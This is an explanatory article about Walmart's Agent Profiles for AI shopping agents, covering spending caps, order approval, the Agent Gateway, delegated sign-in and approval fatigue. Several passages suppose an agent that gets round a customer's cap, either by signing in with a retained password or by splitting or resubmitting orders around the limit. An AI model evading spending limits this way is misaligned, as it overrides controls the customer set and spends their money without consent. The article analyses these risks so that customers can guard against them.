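# Walmart Agent Profiles: spending caps, separate orders and hidden card numbers for AI shopping agents

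## What Walmart announced and what problem it addresses

An Agent Profile is a separate identity for an AI shopping agent inside a customer's Walmart account. The customer still owns the account, but the agent has its own permissions and list of orders. The customer can choose to confirm each order before it goes through or let the agent buy without asking up to a spending cap, and can delete the profile at any time. The agent never sees the payment card number. Walmart introduced Agent Profiles on 21 October 2026 in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, a post on its corporate site. The post also introduced a direct machine connection for agents and a set of terms they must follow.

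An AI shopping agent is software that searches for goods, chooses among them and orders them for a person. A chatbot can suggest pruning shears as a present for a keen gardener, but an agent can also find a pair in a shop, put them in the basket and pay. The best-known example at Walmart is Muse, which Meta released in the United States and Canada in September 2026. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by late October. OpenAI launched always-on agents named Dots the same month, and on the day of Walmart's post Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which can make online purchases with the user's approval. So Walmart was preparing for agents from many companies. It was also preparing for wary customers. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), published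 when Muse came out, reported that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

### Shopping with the customer's password

Until now, an agent that shopped on Walmart's website signed in with the customer's own credentials. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Walmart as saying that the customer's and the agent's purchases therefore "appear together, without any differentiation." A family reviewing a month of groceries can't tell whether someone in the household or an agent chose the second bag of dog food.

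Walmart's complaint about account sharing concerned the order list, but sharing a password causes worse problems. Anyone who has the password can do everything the account allows. The shop can't tell the agent from the customer, so it can't set a lower limit for the agent. The agent can reach saved addresses, past orders and payment settings, whether or not it needs them to buy dog food. The only sure way to shut the agent out is to change the password, which also shuts out anyone else in the household who uses it.

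Walmart's other complaint was that shopping through a browser is "slow and error-prone" for agents, which may get stuck along the way. Its website suits people, who browse, click and sign in for themselves, and an agent using a browser has to imitate them. On each page, the agent has to work out which text describes the product and which button adds it to the basket, then click and wait for the next page to load. A pop-up or a redesigned menu may be enough to stop it.

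Some agents already had a better way to shop at Walmart. In October 2025 Walmart (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI that would soon let customers buy its goods inside ChatGPT through Instant Checkout. A year later the company listed connections with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini "and others" alongside Sparky, its own shopping assistant. But it lacked a common set of rules for outside agents and a place in customers' accounts where they could see and control those agents.

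### The profiles, the Gateway and the terms

The Walmart Agent Gateway lets an AI agent send requests directly to the systems of Walmart or Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of membership warehouses, and get product results back without reading a web page. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a Reuters report from the day of the announcement, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as assistants that can connect through the Gateway.

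According to the Taiwanese news report *Walmart開放Muse代購，AI怎麼改變平台的競爭方式？* (林, 2026), Muse passes on what the customer wants, and Walmart then matches products to the request. In Walmart's example, if a customer always buys the same kind of milk, Walmart can help the agent find it without sharing the rest of the purchase history. This gives the customer more privacy than sharing a password, which would have given the agent access to the whole history.

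It also lets Walmart decide which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor the businesses selling through Walmart can see how Walmart ranks them, as Manic (2026) points out in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*. Walmart ranks the search results on its website too, but a person there can scroll down and see what ranked lower. A customer who uses an agent sees only what the agent brings back.

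Walmart opened the Gateway as a test version for companies and developers, and EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) describes access as limited and by invitation only. Few retailers could offer anything similar. Only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read, according to a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026).

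A customer has a separate Agent Profile for each agent, so a person who uses both Muse and ChatGPT would have two, each with its own permissions and list of purchases. Reuters reported that the tools would be open to anyone with a Walmart account, without requiring Walmart+, the company's paid membership. Walmart wrote that shopping with an agent "won't be for everyone."

Walmart says a profile is created the first time an agent shops through the Gateway, so any customer may have one, but only by using an agent with Gateway access. The controls therefore cover only agents that have agreed to work Walmart's way, though a careful customer might worry more about the others. Someone who prefers a less well-known agent whose makers haven't been invited would still have to give it a password, if Walmart lets that agent in at all, and would get no spending cap or separate order list.

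The terms are Walmart's response to those others and set rules for agents on the Walmart and Sam's Club sites. Among other things, they ban access to payment card data, and Walmart says it may block an agent that breaks them. Walmart also promised that agents will see the same prices as people, saying, "We price products, not people." Home Depot, the home-improvement chain, is taking a similar approach to access. Its chief information officer, Angie Brown, said it will admit an agent that declares what it is and whom it is shopping for, according to PYMNTS. Home Depot and Meta are still discussing how Muse would do that.

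Amazon, by contrast, blocked Muse in September 2026 and showed users a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate its conditions of use, while promoting its own tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. It has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers sent the AI company Perplexity a letter accusing it of covertly using its Comet browser agent to shop in Amazon's store, and Amazon sued in November. EconoTimes notes that the letter is a demand, not a court ruling. Neither EconoTimes nor The Straits Times reports any ruling in the lawsuit.

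### Like adding a cardholder, up to a point

Walmart compared giving an agent a profile to "adding someone as a cardholder on your credit card." The comparison covers most of what a profile does. In both cases, a second user spends on the first user's account under a separate name, and the account holder can set a limit, watch the spending and end the arrangement.

The comparison with a second cardholder overstates the agent's power in one respect. A second cardholder can use the card in any shop that accepts it, but the agent has no card, and its profile works only at Walmart and Sam's Club. Even an agent that went badly wrong could not use the profile to spend the customer's money at another store.

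In other respects the comparison is too reassuring. The bank that enforces a credit card limit doesn't sell the goods, whereas Walmart enforces the cap, keeps the record of what the agent bought and makes money on each sale. That need not lead to abuse, since a retailer that wants people to trust agents has good reason to enforce the limits properly, but the customer has no outside party enforcing the cap. A credit card limit also applies to what the account owes at any time, while Walmart, as Rijo notes, did not state whether its limit applies to each order, each day or each month.

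People hand a card to a husband, a daughter or an employee because they have some idea of that person's judgement. The person also knows they will be asked about any odd spending, which discourages purchases that a card limit would allow. An AI agent isn't deterred by the prospect of being questioned. Another company runs it and can change its behaviour with a software update, and it may act on misleading text it reads while shopping. A customer might reasonably give an agent a much lower limit than they would give a relative, at least until they have watched it shop for a while.

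### What was working in early December 2026

Walmart promised the profiles "in the next month," which, taken strictly, meant by 21 November, but it gave no exact date. On 29 October, PYMNTS still described them as due in November.

Two pieces of news followed, and the earlier one is weak evidence of a launch. On 19 November, Walmart's management discussed agents along with the company's third-quarter results, presenting agents as another way for shoppers to fill a basket. PYMNTS's *Walmart Pairs Membership Growth With an AI Agent Push* (2026) says in its summary that Walmart "is giving shoppers" a way to set limits and permissions, which could describe a working feature or a plan.

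In a press release on 24 November, carried by Targeted News Service, Walmart said customers could shop its Black Friday deals with Muse "Starting today." *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the new service runs on the Agent Gateway and combines finding a product and paying for it in "one experience." So the Gateway was open to at least one large agent three days after the month was up. If Walmart still creates a profile the first time an agent shops through the Gateway, as it said in October, customers who have bought something through Muse should have one.

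The most direct evidence on the profiles is second-hand. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), an automated news digest dated 25 November, cites the technology site The Verge as reporting that Muse buys through Agent Profiles. It says customers can set limits, approve transactions and check the history of what the agent bought, which matches the October promises. The digest does not test these controls.

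At least one journalist, Amanda Caswell, has tried the shopping, and wrote about it on 25 November in Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*. As 林 retells it, Caswell wanted a present for a husband who spends a lot of time on yard work and did not mention a budget. Muse asked for one, listed several products and stopped for Caswell to review them. The husband already owned some of them. This is decent evidence that Muse can search Walmart's products and that it pauses for the customer. The retelling doesn't get as far as a payment, so it doesn't show whether a spending cap holds.

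林 also found a mismatch between the two companies' rules. Walmart lets an agent check out automatically in certain authorised cases, but Meta's description of Muse still requires the customer to approve every purchase. When both rules apply to an order, the stricter one decides, so a customer who gave Muse a $100 cap would presumably still have to approve a $12 order. The cap may therefore have no effect on Muse at the moment. It would start to matter if Meta relaxed its rule, or if a customer connected an agent whose makers allow it to buy without approval.

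Agent Profiles probably went live for Muse on or about 24 November, though no source confirms this. That one digest is the only evidence that customers can see the spending limits and the separate order history. In October, Reuters named ChatGPT and Gemini as assistants that the Gateway would serve, but it is unclear from the late November launch reports, which are about Muse, whether customers can set up a profile for either of them yet.

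## Connecting an agent to a Walmart account

A customer starts in the agent's app, for example by asking Muse to reorder dog food. Muse's first use of the Gateway creates its profile. The customer then signs in to Walmart to link that profile to their account. Rijo reports that only Walmart sees the sign-in, so Muse doesn't receive the password. Walmart described this sequence in October, before customers could use it.

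The profile is created before the customer signs in. Until then, Walmart can't know whose account Muse is shopping for, so the new profile is presumably an empty record that belongs to no one. Muse might be able to search for dog food at that point, but it should not be able to order any. Signing in ties the profile to an account with a stored card and a home address.

### Delegated authorisation, step by step

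Linking an agent this way is a form of delegated authorisation, which means giving software limited, revocable access to an account without giving it the password. Many people have done the same thing to let a scheduling app read their Google calendar. The app sends them to Google's page to sign in, and Google then gives the app a separate credential. The most common standard for this is OAuth.

Walmart's setup has the same outline, but Walmart has described only parts of it. The rest is inference from how such systems normally work.

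| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks for access, and the customer's device opens Walmart's sign-in page | Walmart says setup starts in the agent's app; the jump to the sign-in page is inference |
| Sign-in | The customer signs in to Walmart | Walmart's description |
| Consent | The customer authorises the agent and either keeps order approval, the default, or sets a spending cap | Walmart's description, except for what the screen shows |
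| Credential | Walmart gives the agent a long string of characters that works only for that agent and that account | Inference |
| Later requests | The agent sends the credential each time, and Walmart checks the request against the profile's permissions | Walmart promises the permissions; the check on every request is inference |

The credential gives an agent limited access to the customer's account. Walmart can give one credential to Muse and another to ChatGPT, so the customer can revoke either agent's access without affecting the other's or changing the account password.

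A thief who copied Muse's credential could use it too, so these systems usually make credentials expire quickly and have the software renew them. But the thief could only do what Muse can do. If the customer had kept order approval on, the thief could fill a basket but not place the order, whereas someone who stole the customer's password could buy whatever they liked.

The inferred steps are ordinary practice in the payments industry. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for retailers that want to sell to agents, warns that a shop that can't recognise the customer behind an agent will see every visit as an anonymous session. Mastercard, Visa and American Express all address this by sending an identity token with the agent's requests. Mastercard also tells retailers to test that their systems can authenticate an agent's requests and reject purchases outside the agreed scope. Walmart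 may do these things differently, but it has to do them somehow, because it can't hold Muse to a $50 cap without knowing which orders come from Muse.

### The connection itself

The Gateway connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026). MCP is an open standard that a service uses to give AI agents a list of available actions, such as searching for a product, and the details each action requires. The agent picks an action, sends the details in the set format and gets the result back as data.

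The report is plausible because ChatGPT and Claude already use MCP to reach outside services. Walmart has not confirmed it, and the company's one-sentence summary of the announcement mentions the Gateway but no protocol.

MCP specifies how requests and results are sent, but not how much an agent may spend, so Walmart has to enforce the cap in its own systems. Walmart can also control agents by limiting the actions it offers them. Approved agents can search for products, add them to a basket, place orders and track deliveries, according to *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. If the Gateway offers only those four actions, an agent can't use it to add a new delivery address.

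### What the agent learns about the customer

When Walmart finds a customer's usual milk for an agent, the agent learns nothing else from the order history. But an agent that also asked for the usual bread, nappies, cold medicine and so on would soon have much of that history. Walmart could prevent this by limiting how many such requests an agent can make, or by answering them only when the customer is about to buy. Its rules allow agents to look only at information they need for the task, but it's unclear whether anything in the Gateway enforces this.

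The agent's maker can also keep its own records. If a family buys its groceries through Muse every week for a year, Meta could work out most of what they eat, even if Walmart never shares any past orders. What Meta does with that knowledge depends on its privacy policy and the customer's Muse settings, and the Agent Profile doesn't limit it. A customer who links an agent for the privacy benefits therefore has reason to read the agent's privacy settings as well as Walmart's.

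Walmart's promises also don't cover delivery. Walmart can fill in the address from the account without showing it to the agent, just as it can charge a stored card. But an agent that tracks deliveries will learn when parcels arrive and may also learn where they are delivered.

Linking an agent also gives Walmart information. Greg Buzek, president of the retail research firm IHL Group, said in 虎嗅网 that an outside agent such as Muse could collect Amazon's prices and descriptions, while Amazon might not find out who was shopping, what they wanted or why they chose one product over another. Knowing this about shoppers helps Amazon sell advertising, which brought in about $68.6 billion in 2025.

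The sign-in solves much of this problem for Walmart by telling it who the customer is and what the agent requested on their behalf, though the reasons for a choice may stay in the customer's conversation with Muse. Mastercard says retailers can personalise prices once they recognise the person behind an agent. Walmart's promise to show agents and people the same prices therefore matters more after the sign-in, when Walmart would be able to break it.

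### The rules for agents

The Gateway is invitation-only, so an agent needs Walmart's permission to use it, which developers can request on a web page. The agent then needs permission from each customer to use their account.

An agent must also follow Walmart's terms for agents. Walmart calls these terms new, but James (2026) calls them updated in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*. Sunil, citing a report by The Verge, lists the main rules: agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends," may not change the customer's payment method, and may look only at the information they need to complete the task.

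Walmart can enforce some of these rules much better than others. The rule on payment methods is easy to enforce, at least in the Gateway, because Walmart can leave out the action it forbids.

The rule about the shopper's intentions is much harder to enforce. Suppose a customer asks for a small bag of dog food and the agent orders a large one. Walmart receives an ordinary order for a large bag and doesn't see the customer's conversation with the agent. It would probably find out about the mistake only if the customer complained, and even then it might have to ask the agent's maker for a record of the conversation. The rule won't prevent an agent's first wrong order, but it gives Walmart grounds to act against an agent that keeps getting orders wrong.

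Blocking an agent for breaking the terms is also a blunt punishment. If Walmart blocked Muse, everyone who shops with Muse would lose the service, including customers it had served well, and Walmart would lose their orders. Walmart would lose less by blocking a small agent that few people use. It might reasonably give a big agent that made occasional mistakes a warning and time to fix them, but customers would keep using the agent in the meantime.

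### Agents that still use the password

The profile controls what an agent does through the Gateway. An agent that signs in on Walmart's website with the customer's password bypasses the Gateway, so Walmart has no profile to check its orders against, and neither the cap nor order approval applies.

Walmart didn't announce an end to this kind of shopping, but its agent terms apply on its websites as well as in the Gateway. In a browser, even the rule on payment methods depends on the agent following it, because an agent can click the button for adding a card on the account page.

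Walmart's general terms put most of the risk on the customer. Under the version dated 6 May (Walmart, 2026), customers are "solely responsible" for keeping their passwords secure, and Walmart accepts no responsibility for losses from unauthorised use of an account. The terms also forbid people to gather material from the site with any robot or "automatic device" without Walmart's written consent, or to let anyone else do so. An agent that reads twenty product pages to compare dog food arguably does this, so a customer who gives it a password might be breaking the terms too. Walmart can close an account for any reason.

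Walmart has since revised those terms, effective 9 September. According to ConductAtlas' *walmart terms of use*, a machine-written summary of the changes, the new version adds restrictions on scraping the site and on using its data to train AI. The summary doesn't mention any exception for shopping agents.

Walmart would have to detect a browser agent before enforcing any of this against it. Websites commonly look for signs such as clicks that come too fast, or visits from the internet addresses of data centres instead of homes. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon still blocked it, which suggests that detection can work.

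But some agents are harder to spot. Perplexity's Comet is a browser that runs on the customer's own computer, so its visits come from the customer's internet address. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, and Sunil reports that earlier in 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using it to access Amazon's website. Comet's users had chosen to shop with it, but their permission evidently wasn't enough to keep it on the site.

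Walmart has less reason than Amazon to look for these agents. It wants their orders, and a customer whose agent stops working may shop elsewhere. Walmart will probably block agents that cause trouble and tolerate many of the others, so customers shouldn't rely on it to catch an agent that has their password.

Giving an agent both a profile and the password may be the riskiest arrangement. A customer might give an agent the password, later link it properly with a $50 cap, and forget that it still has the password. If the agent then tries to place a $70 order through the Gateway, Walmart won't accept it without approval. An agent built to keep trying until a task is done might then sign in to the website as the customer and buy the same goods there. It needn't be malicious to do this, since people like agents partly because they find another way when the first one fails.

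The customer probably wouldn't notice either, because the agent's own order list would show nothing over $50 and the $70 purchase would appear among the household's orders. Even deleting the profile wouldn't shut the agent out if it could still sign in as the customer.

### After sharing a password

Anyone who has given an agent their Walmart password should change it before relying on a profile. They should also sign out of Walmart on every device, since a browser already signed in may stay signed in after the password changes. Any other account that uses the same password should get a new one too.

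The customer then has to keep the new password from the agent. Agents can store passwords in several places, including saved logins, notes about the user and old conversations, and the customer should delete Walmart login details from all of them. If the agent works in the customer's everyday browser, that browser may fill in the new password automatically. Giving the agent a separate browser with no saved passwords would avoid this.

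It's also worth checking the account for changes. The agent could have added an address or a card, or set up a repeat delivery, and a new password won't undo these.

After that, the customer can link the agent through its app. They should type the password themselves, preferably on a device the agent doesn't control, since an agent that can see the screen may also be able to see the sign-in. They should also check that the page really belongs to Walmart. Linking an agent gets people used to following a link from a chat and entering a password, a habit that someone running a fake sign-in page could exploit.

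If the agent has no access to the Gateway, the safest choice is to let it search and compare products without signing in, then have the customer place the order. This is less convenient, but the agent still does the tedious part and can't spend anything.

Finally, a second sign-in step, such as a code sent to the customer, makes an old or leaked password much less useful. The code should go to a phone, not to an email account that the agent can read, because many people connect their agents to their email.

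## Approving each order or setting a spending cap

At first, the customer must approve each order a linked agent places. The agent can buy without approval only if the customer sets a spending cap. Rijo points out that Walmart's figures of $50, $100 and $200 are only examples, so a customer could presumably choose another amount, such as $20 or $75.

KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*, which relies on The Verge's reporting, dates the launch with Muse to 23 November. According to the Walmart instructions it relays, customers set up the Agent Profile, including a spending limit, when they first add something to the basket. At that point Muse hasn't bought anything for them, so they know very little about how well it shops.

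It's unclear how the set-up screen presents the choice. If it has a box for a spending limit and no obvious way to skip it, many people will end up with a cap even though approval is officially the default. A customer who wants to confirm every order can look for the approval option and, if they can't find it, enter the smallest amount the screen accepts.

EconoTimes reported in October that Walmart may also ask customers to confirm an order that falls within the cap. Walmart hasn't said when it would do this. Banks text customers about unusual payments, and Walmart might likewise look for unusual activity, such as a fifth order in one day. Asking then could stop a faulty agent early. But Walmart has only reserved the right to ask, so the possibility of a check isn't a good reason to choose a higher cap. The check could also delay a good order while the customer is asleep.

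The spending cap is worth choosing carefully even for Muse, although Meta still requires approval for every purchase. If Meta dropped that rule, orders under a cap set during the Black Friday sales could start going through without approval months later, when the user had forgotten about it. KBY Technologies says it would worry most about a limit that people set once and forget.

### Which setting suits which purchases

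Approving each order lets the customer catch a mistake before paying for it. The customer also doesn't need to know how Walmart calculates the cap, since the agent can't spend anything without approval.

Approving each order takes the customer's attention and delays the purchase, and a sale may end before they see the request. Walmart Business, the company's service for organisations, already has similar approvals. *Spend Limits*, a copy of a Walmart Business help page, says that an order expires and Walmart cancels it if nobody approves it in time. For a pickup or delivery order that will be ready within two days, the approver has 30 minutes. Walmart hasn't said whether approvals for agents expire too. If they do, a customer who spends an hour in a meeting could miss the request and have their grocery order cancelled.

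A spending cap works best for repeat purchases, where there is little to decide. A family that buys the same dog food every three weeks gains almost nothing from approving each of the 17 orders a year. An agent that reorders the food before it runs out, even when everyone is away, might help the family a lot.

Most people seem to prefer approving each order. In January, the research company Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers how much of a purchase they would hand over to AI. Even for cheap goods such as household supplies and personal care products, at most 11% would let AI make the decision. More would let AI narrow the options, with 31% willing to do so for household supplies and 28% for personal electronics.

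The survey is small, and the 11% could easily be off by three percentage points either way. It also predates Muse by eight months. More importantly, letting AI decide what to buy isn't the same as letting it pay. Someone who tells an agent to reorder a particular bag of dog food has already made the decision, and might set a cap for that while refusing to let the agent pick a brand. So the 11% probably understates how many people would use a cap for some of their shopping.

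A separate Gartner survey of 846 US consumers in late 2025 provides evidence on why people want to stay involved. In it, 54% of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said they had to double-check all the information it gave them, and 62% said information from AI tools had wasted their time. A customer who has to check everything saves little time by using an agent, with or without a spending cap.

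The type of product also matters. Walmart (2025) found in its own survey that shoppers were more comfortable using digital assistants for household essentials than for furniture or groceries. According to 虎嗅网, however, the marketing professor Luca Cian found that people trust AI recommendations more for practical goods, including food, paper towels and cleaning products, than for clothes and other matters of taste. Perhaps people will let an agent reorder packaged food such as pasta but not choose fresh produce such as tomatoes.

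A customer can't express a preference like that with a spending cap, because the cap is only an amount of money. A $100 cap would allow either $60 of washing powder or a $60 jacket. Because each agent has its own profile, the customer could partly get around this by giving one agent a cap and using it only for household supplies, while keeping order approval on for another agent that helps with everything else. The first agent could still buy a jacket, but it would have less reason to.

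### What to check before approving

Walmart's terms tell customers to "review and verify the Output" of AI tools "before making any purchases," according to ConductAtlas. The clause seems to be about Walmart's own AI tools, but it may matter for Muse too, since KBY Technologies reports that Muse finds products through Sparky, Walmart's assistant. A customer who sets a spending cap can't follow this advice, because the agent buys before anyone has checked its choices.

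A customer with order approval on should check five things:

- The item. Agents can easily confuse sizes, flavours and model numbers, and a printer cartridge for the wrong printer is useless.
- The seller. Other businesses also sell through Walmart's website, and their delivery times and return rules may differ from Walmart's.
- The quantity. "12" could mean one pack of twelve cans or twelve packs.
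- The total, including tax, delivery and any tip. EconoTimes reports that Walmart will display fees before purchase.
- The address. If the last order was a present for a sister in Ohio, the dog food could end up there as well.

Customers pay for Muse orders inside their conversation with Muse, so the request for approval may well be Muse's own summary of the basket. If Muse has mistaken a twelve-pack of soup for a single can, its summary will probably contain the same mistake. The total is more useful for catching the error, because it should come from Walmart and $18 is too much for one can of soup. For an expensive order, the customer could check the basket in Walmart's own app, if the basket appears there.

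### How carefully people review requests

Order approval only works if the customer reads the requests. The best measurements of whether people read approval requests come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

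Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Neither number proves that people are careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless, and a programmer who read every one carefully would still approve nearly all of them.

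A test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. The developer site Hyrax reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic checker stopped 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so many of the commands must have been hard to recognise. Shoppers have an easier job, because most people can tell that something is wrong with an order for nine bags of dog food, while a harmful line of code may look much like a harmless one. Shoppers also get fewer requests than programmers and are spending their own money. They will probably do better than 13.6%, though it's hard to say by how much.

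Anthropic also had an interest in publishing these numbers because poor results for human reviewers supported its move to make the automatic checker the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. But Simon Willison, a programmer who doesn't take all of Anthropic's safety claims at face value, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real." He also points out that the automatic checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

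Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, a much higher rate than for single commands. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through smaller requests by reflex. The difference may have another cause, since a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, it suggests that a shopper should have the agent put together one weekly basket and ask for approval once. A family that buys 30 items a week would then get 52 requests a year. If the agent asked about each item, the family would get 1,560 and would probably soon stop reading them.

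People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it work without asking for approval about 20% of the time, while people with at least 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approving every step.

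Shoppers who switch from approving each order to setting a cap can't easily copy programmers, who can watch Claude Code at work and stop it halfway through. A shopping agent may place an order in seconds while the customer is doing something else, and by the time they notice, they will have to cancel the order or return the goods. A customer with a cap therefore needs to check the agent's orders regularly. How much the agent can spend between checks depends on what the cap covers.

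### Per order, per day or per month

It is still unclear after the launch with Muse whether the cap applies to each order, each day or each month. KBY Technologies says customers can set a limit but doesn't give its period. *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart* (Сизов, 26 November 2026) confirms that customers can set limits and require approval, but doesn't give a period either.

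The cap may apply to total spending across orders rather than to each order. 虎嗅网 wrote on 16 November that the agent's permission stops once the allowance is used up, which wouldn't make sense for a limit on each order. But the article came out before the launch and doesn't quote Walmart on this point, so the writer may have guessed. Walmart's comparison with a credit card also suggests a cap on total spending, though Walmart may not have meant it so precisely.

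In Walmart Business, which serves organisations, an administrator can already set a limit for each order, a monthly limit, or both. The monthly balance resets on the first of the month, according to a guide from APSU, a Tennessee university whose staff buy through Walmart Business. Walmart could have reused either kind of limit for Agent Profiles, so this doesn't show which one it chose.

A customer whose agent is allowed to buy alone could test whether the cap applies to each order or to a running total by setting it at $20 and having the agent place two separate $12 orders on the same day. If both go through without a request for approval, the cap probably applies to each order. If Walmart stops the second one, the cap is probably a running total, and a third $12 order the next day would show whether it resets daily. Walmart's extra confirmations could confuse the result, so the test would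 be worth repeating. It is harder to run with Muse, which asks about every purchase.

### Maximum exposure

Maximum exposure is the most an agent could spend without approval before the customer stops it. With order approval on, it is zero. With a cap of C dollars, it depends on what the cap applies to:

- If the cap applies to each order, maximum exposure is C times the number of orders the agent places.
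- If the cap applies to each day or month, maximum exposure is C times the number of days or months that have begun before the customer steps in.

For example, suppose a customer sets a $100 cap and the agent develops a fault, perhaps repeating orders because it fails to register that they have gone through. It places five $99 orders a day for seven days before the customer notices. In the table, all seven days fall within one calendar month. The table also includes a fourth possibility, an allowance that doesn't reset until the customer renews it, which best fits 虎嗅网's description.

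| The cap applies to | Maximum exposure | Amount the faulty agent spends |
|---|---|---|
| Each order | $3,500 for 35 orders | $3,465 |
| Each day | $700 | $693 |
| Each month | $100 | $99 |
| Everything until the customer renews it | $100 | $99 |

The first $99 order leaves only $1 under the cap, so the agent can't place another until the next morning if the cap is daily, or until the next month if it's monthly.

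The same $100 cap could therefore allow a loss of $99 or of $3,465. The loss could be even larger, because a cap on each order doesn't limit the number of orders. An agent that placed 20 a day would spend $13,860 in the same week, unless Walmart asked for confirmation or the bank declined the card.

Checking orders more often saves a lot of money if the cap applies to each order. A customer who checked every evening would stop the agent after five orders totaling $495. With a monthly cap, checking daily would save nothing in this example, because the agent spends the full $99 on the first day.

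A fault can run into one more calendar day or month than people expect. If it starts at noon on a Monday and the customer notices at noon the following Monday, it has run on eight calendar days, so the maximum exposure under a daily cap is $800. If that week runs into a new month, the maximum exposure under a monthly cap is $200.

A customer with several agents has to add up the exposure for each. If Muse has a daily cap of $100 and ChatGPT has one of $50, together they could spend $150 a day, or $1,050 in seven days. Reports of Walmart's announcement describe limits for each agent but none for the whole account. Two agents are unlikely to go wrong in the same week by coincidence, but they could if both were reacting to the same mistake on Walmart's side, such as a missing order confirmation.

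### Spending twice the cap in four minutes

A limit that resets also allows a burst of spending around the reset. Suppose a $100 daily cap resets at midnight. An agent could place a $99 order at 11:58 p.m. and another at 12:02 a.m., spending $198 in four minutes without breaking the limit. A monthly cap has the same weakness, but it resets only once a month.

An agent built to keep trying might get around the cap by accident. If Walmart turned down its second order at 11:59 p.m., the agent might send it again a few minutes later, and this time it would go through. Walmart could prevent this by counting everything the agent had bought in the previous 24 hours instead of starting again at midnight. Until Walmart explains how the cap works, a $100 cap is risky for a customer who can't afford to lose $200 in one evening.

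### A $140 basket and a $100 cap

The cap can also interfere with ordinary shopping. Walmart hasn't described in detail what happens if an agent fills a basket with $140 of weekly groceries for a family whose cap is $100. In Walmart Business, an order over the limit waits for an administrator's approval, and the obvious equivalent would be to ask the customer. The family would then confirm one large order a week, and the agent could make smaller purchases on its own.

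If Walmart rejected the order instead, the agent might leave out $40 worth of food or split the basket into two orders of $70. With a cap on each order, both would go through, and the family would spend $140 without anyone confirming it and might pay two delivery fees. With a daily cap, the second order would take the total over $100, so the family might get some of the food that evening and the rest the next day.

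Walmart's terms forbid agents to act beyond what the shopper intends, but it's hard to say that splitting the basket does so, because the family did want all the groceries. They also wanted to be asked before spending more than $100. Walmart could apply the cap to the combined total of orders placed close together.

The family could raise the cap, but no single amount would suit them. A $150 cap on each order would cover the weekly groceries, but it would also allow any number of other orders of up to $150. A monthly cap would have to be $700 to cover a month with five shopping days, and the agent could spend all of it on a television.

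Limiting both each order and the monthly total would solve most of this. With limits of $150 per order and $700 per month, the agent could buy the weekly groceries, but it couldn't buy the television or spend thousands of dollars on small orders. Administrators can already set both limits in Walmart Business. Amazon Business' *Configure Spend Limits* (2025) describes a simpler system, in which an administrator either sets a limit for orders or chooses to review all of them. Ordinary customers with an AI agent arguably need the monthly limit more than an office does, since an employee is unlikely to place the same order 35 times in a week.

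### What else counts towards the cap

The customer also needs to know which costs Walmart counts. It hasn't explained how the cap treats any of these:

- Taxes. Goods priced at $95 come to $102.60 with 8% sales tax, which is over a $100 cap if Walmart counts the tax.
- Delivery fees. If they don't count, an agent that places many small orders could add a lot to the bill while staying under the cap. Displaying the fees before purchase doesn't help a customer who isn't there to see them.
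- Tips. A customer may tip a delivery driver when ordering or change the tip afterwards, so an order could go over the cap after Walmart has accepted it.
- Substitutions. If the shop runs out of the usual coffee and sends a more expensive one, a $98 basket could turn into a $103 one. Walmart might check the cap again at that point or only when the agent places the order.
- Subscriptions. A $30 monthly delivery fits under a $100 cap but costs $360 a year. Walmart might count every delivery or only the first.
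- Refunds. If the agent buys a $60 kettle and the customer returns it, the $60 may or may not become available to the agent again. If it does, the agent could buy more than $100 of goods in a month under a $100 monthly cap, and the customer could be waiting for one refund while paying for the next purchase.

Subscriptions probably matter most, because they can continue after the customer has forgotten them. A customer could reasonably tell the agent never to start one, though Walmart may have no setting that enforces this.

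### Choosing a number

Until Walmart says otherwise, it is safest to assume that the cap applies to each order and excludes fees and tips. The customer can then base the cap on how much they could afford to lose. Someone who could afford to lose $200, checks the agent's orders once a week and thinks a faulty agent might place one order a day would divide $200 by seven and set a cap of about $28. If they checked every day, they could set it at $200, although few people would want an agent to make a $200 purchase on its own.

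A cap of $28 won't cover a family's groceries, but it may cover dog food, washing powder and light bulbs, which people seem most willing to let an agent buy. It would be sensible to start by approving every order, even for these items. If the agent gets the same order right five or six times in a row, the customer has some evidence that it can place that order without approval. They have learned much less about how it would choose a present, and the cap won't stop it from buying the wrong thing for less than $28.

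## What hiding the card number prevents

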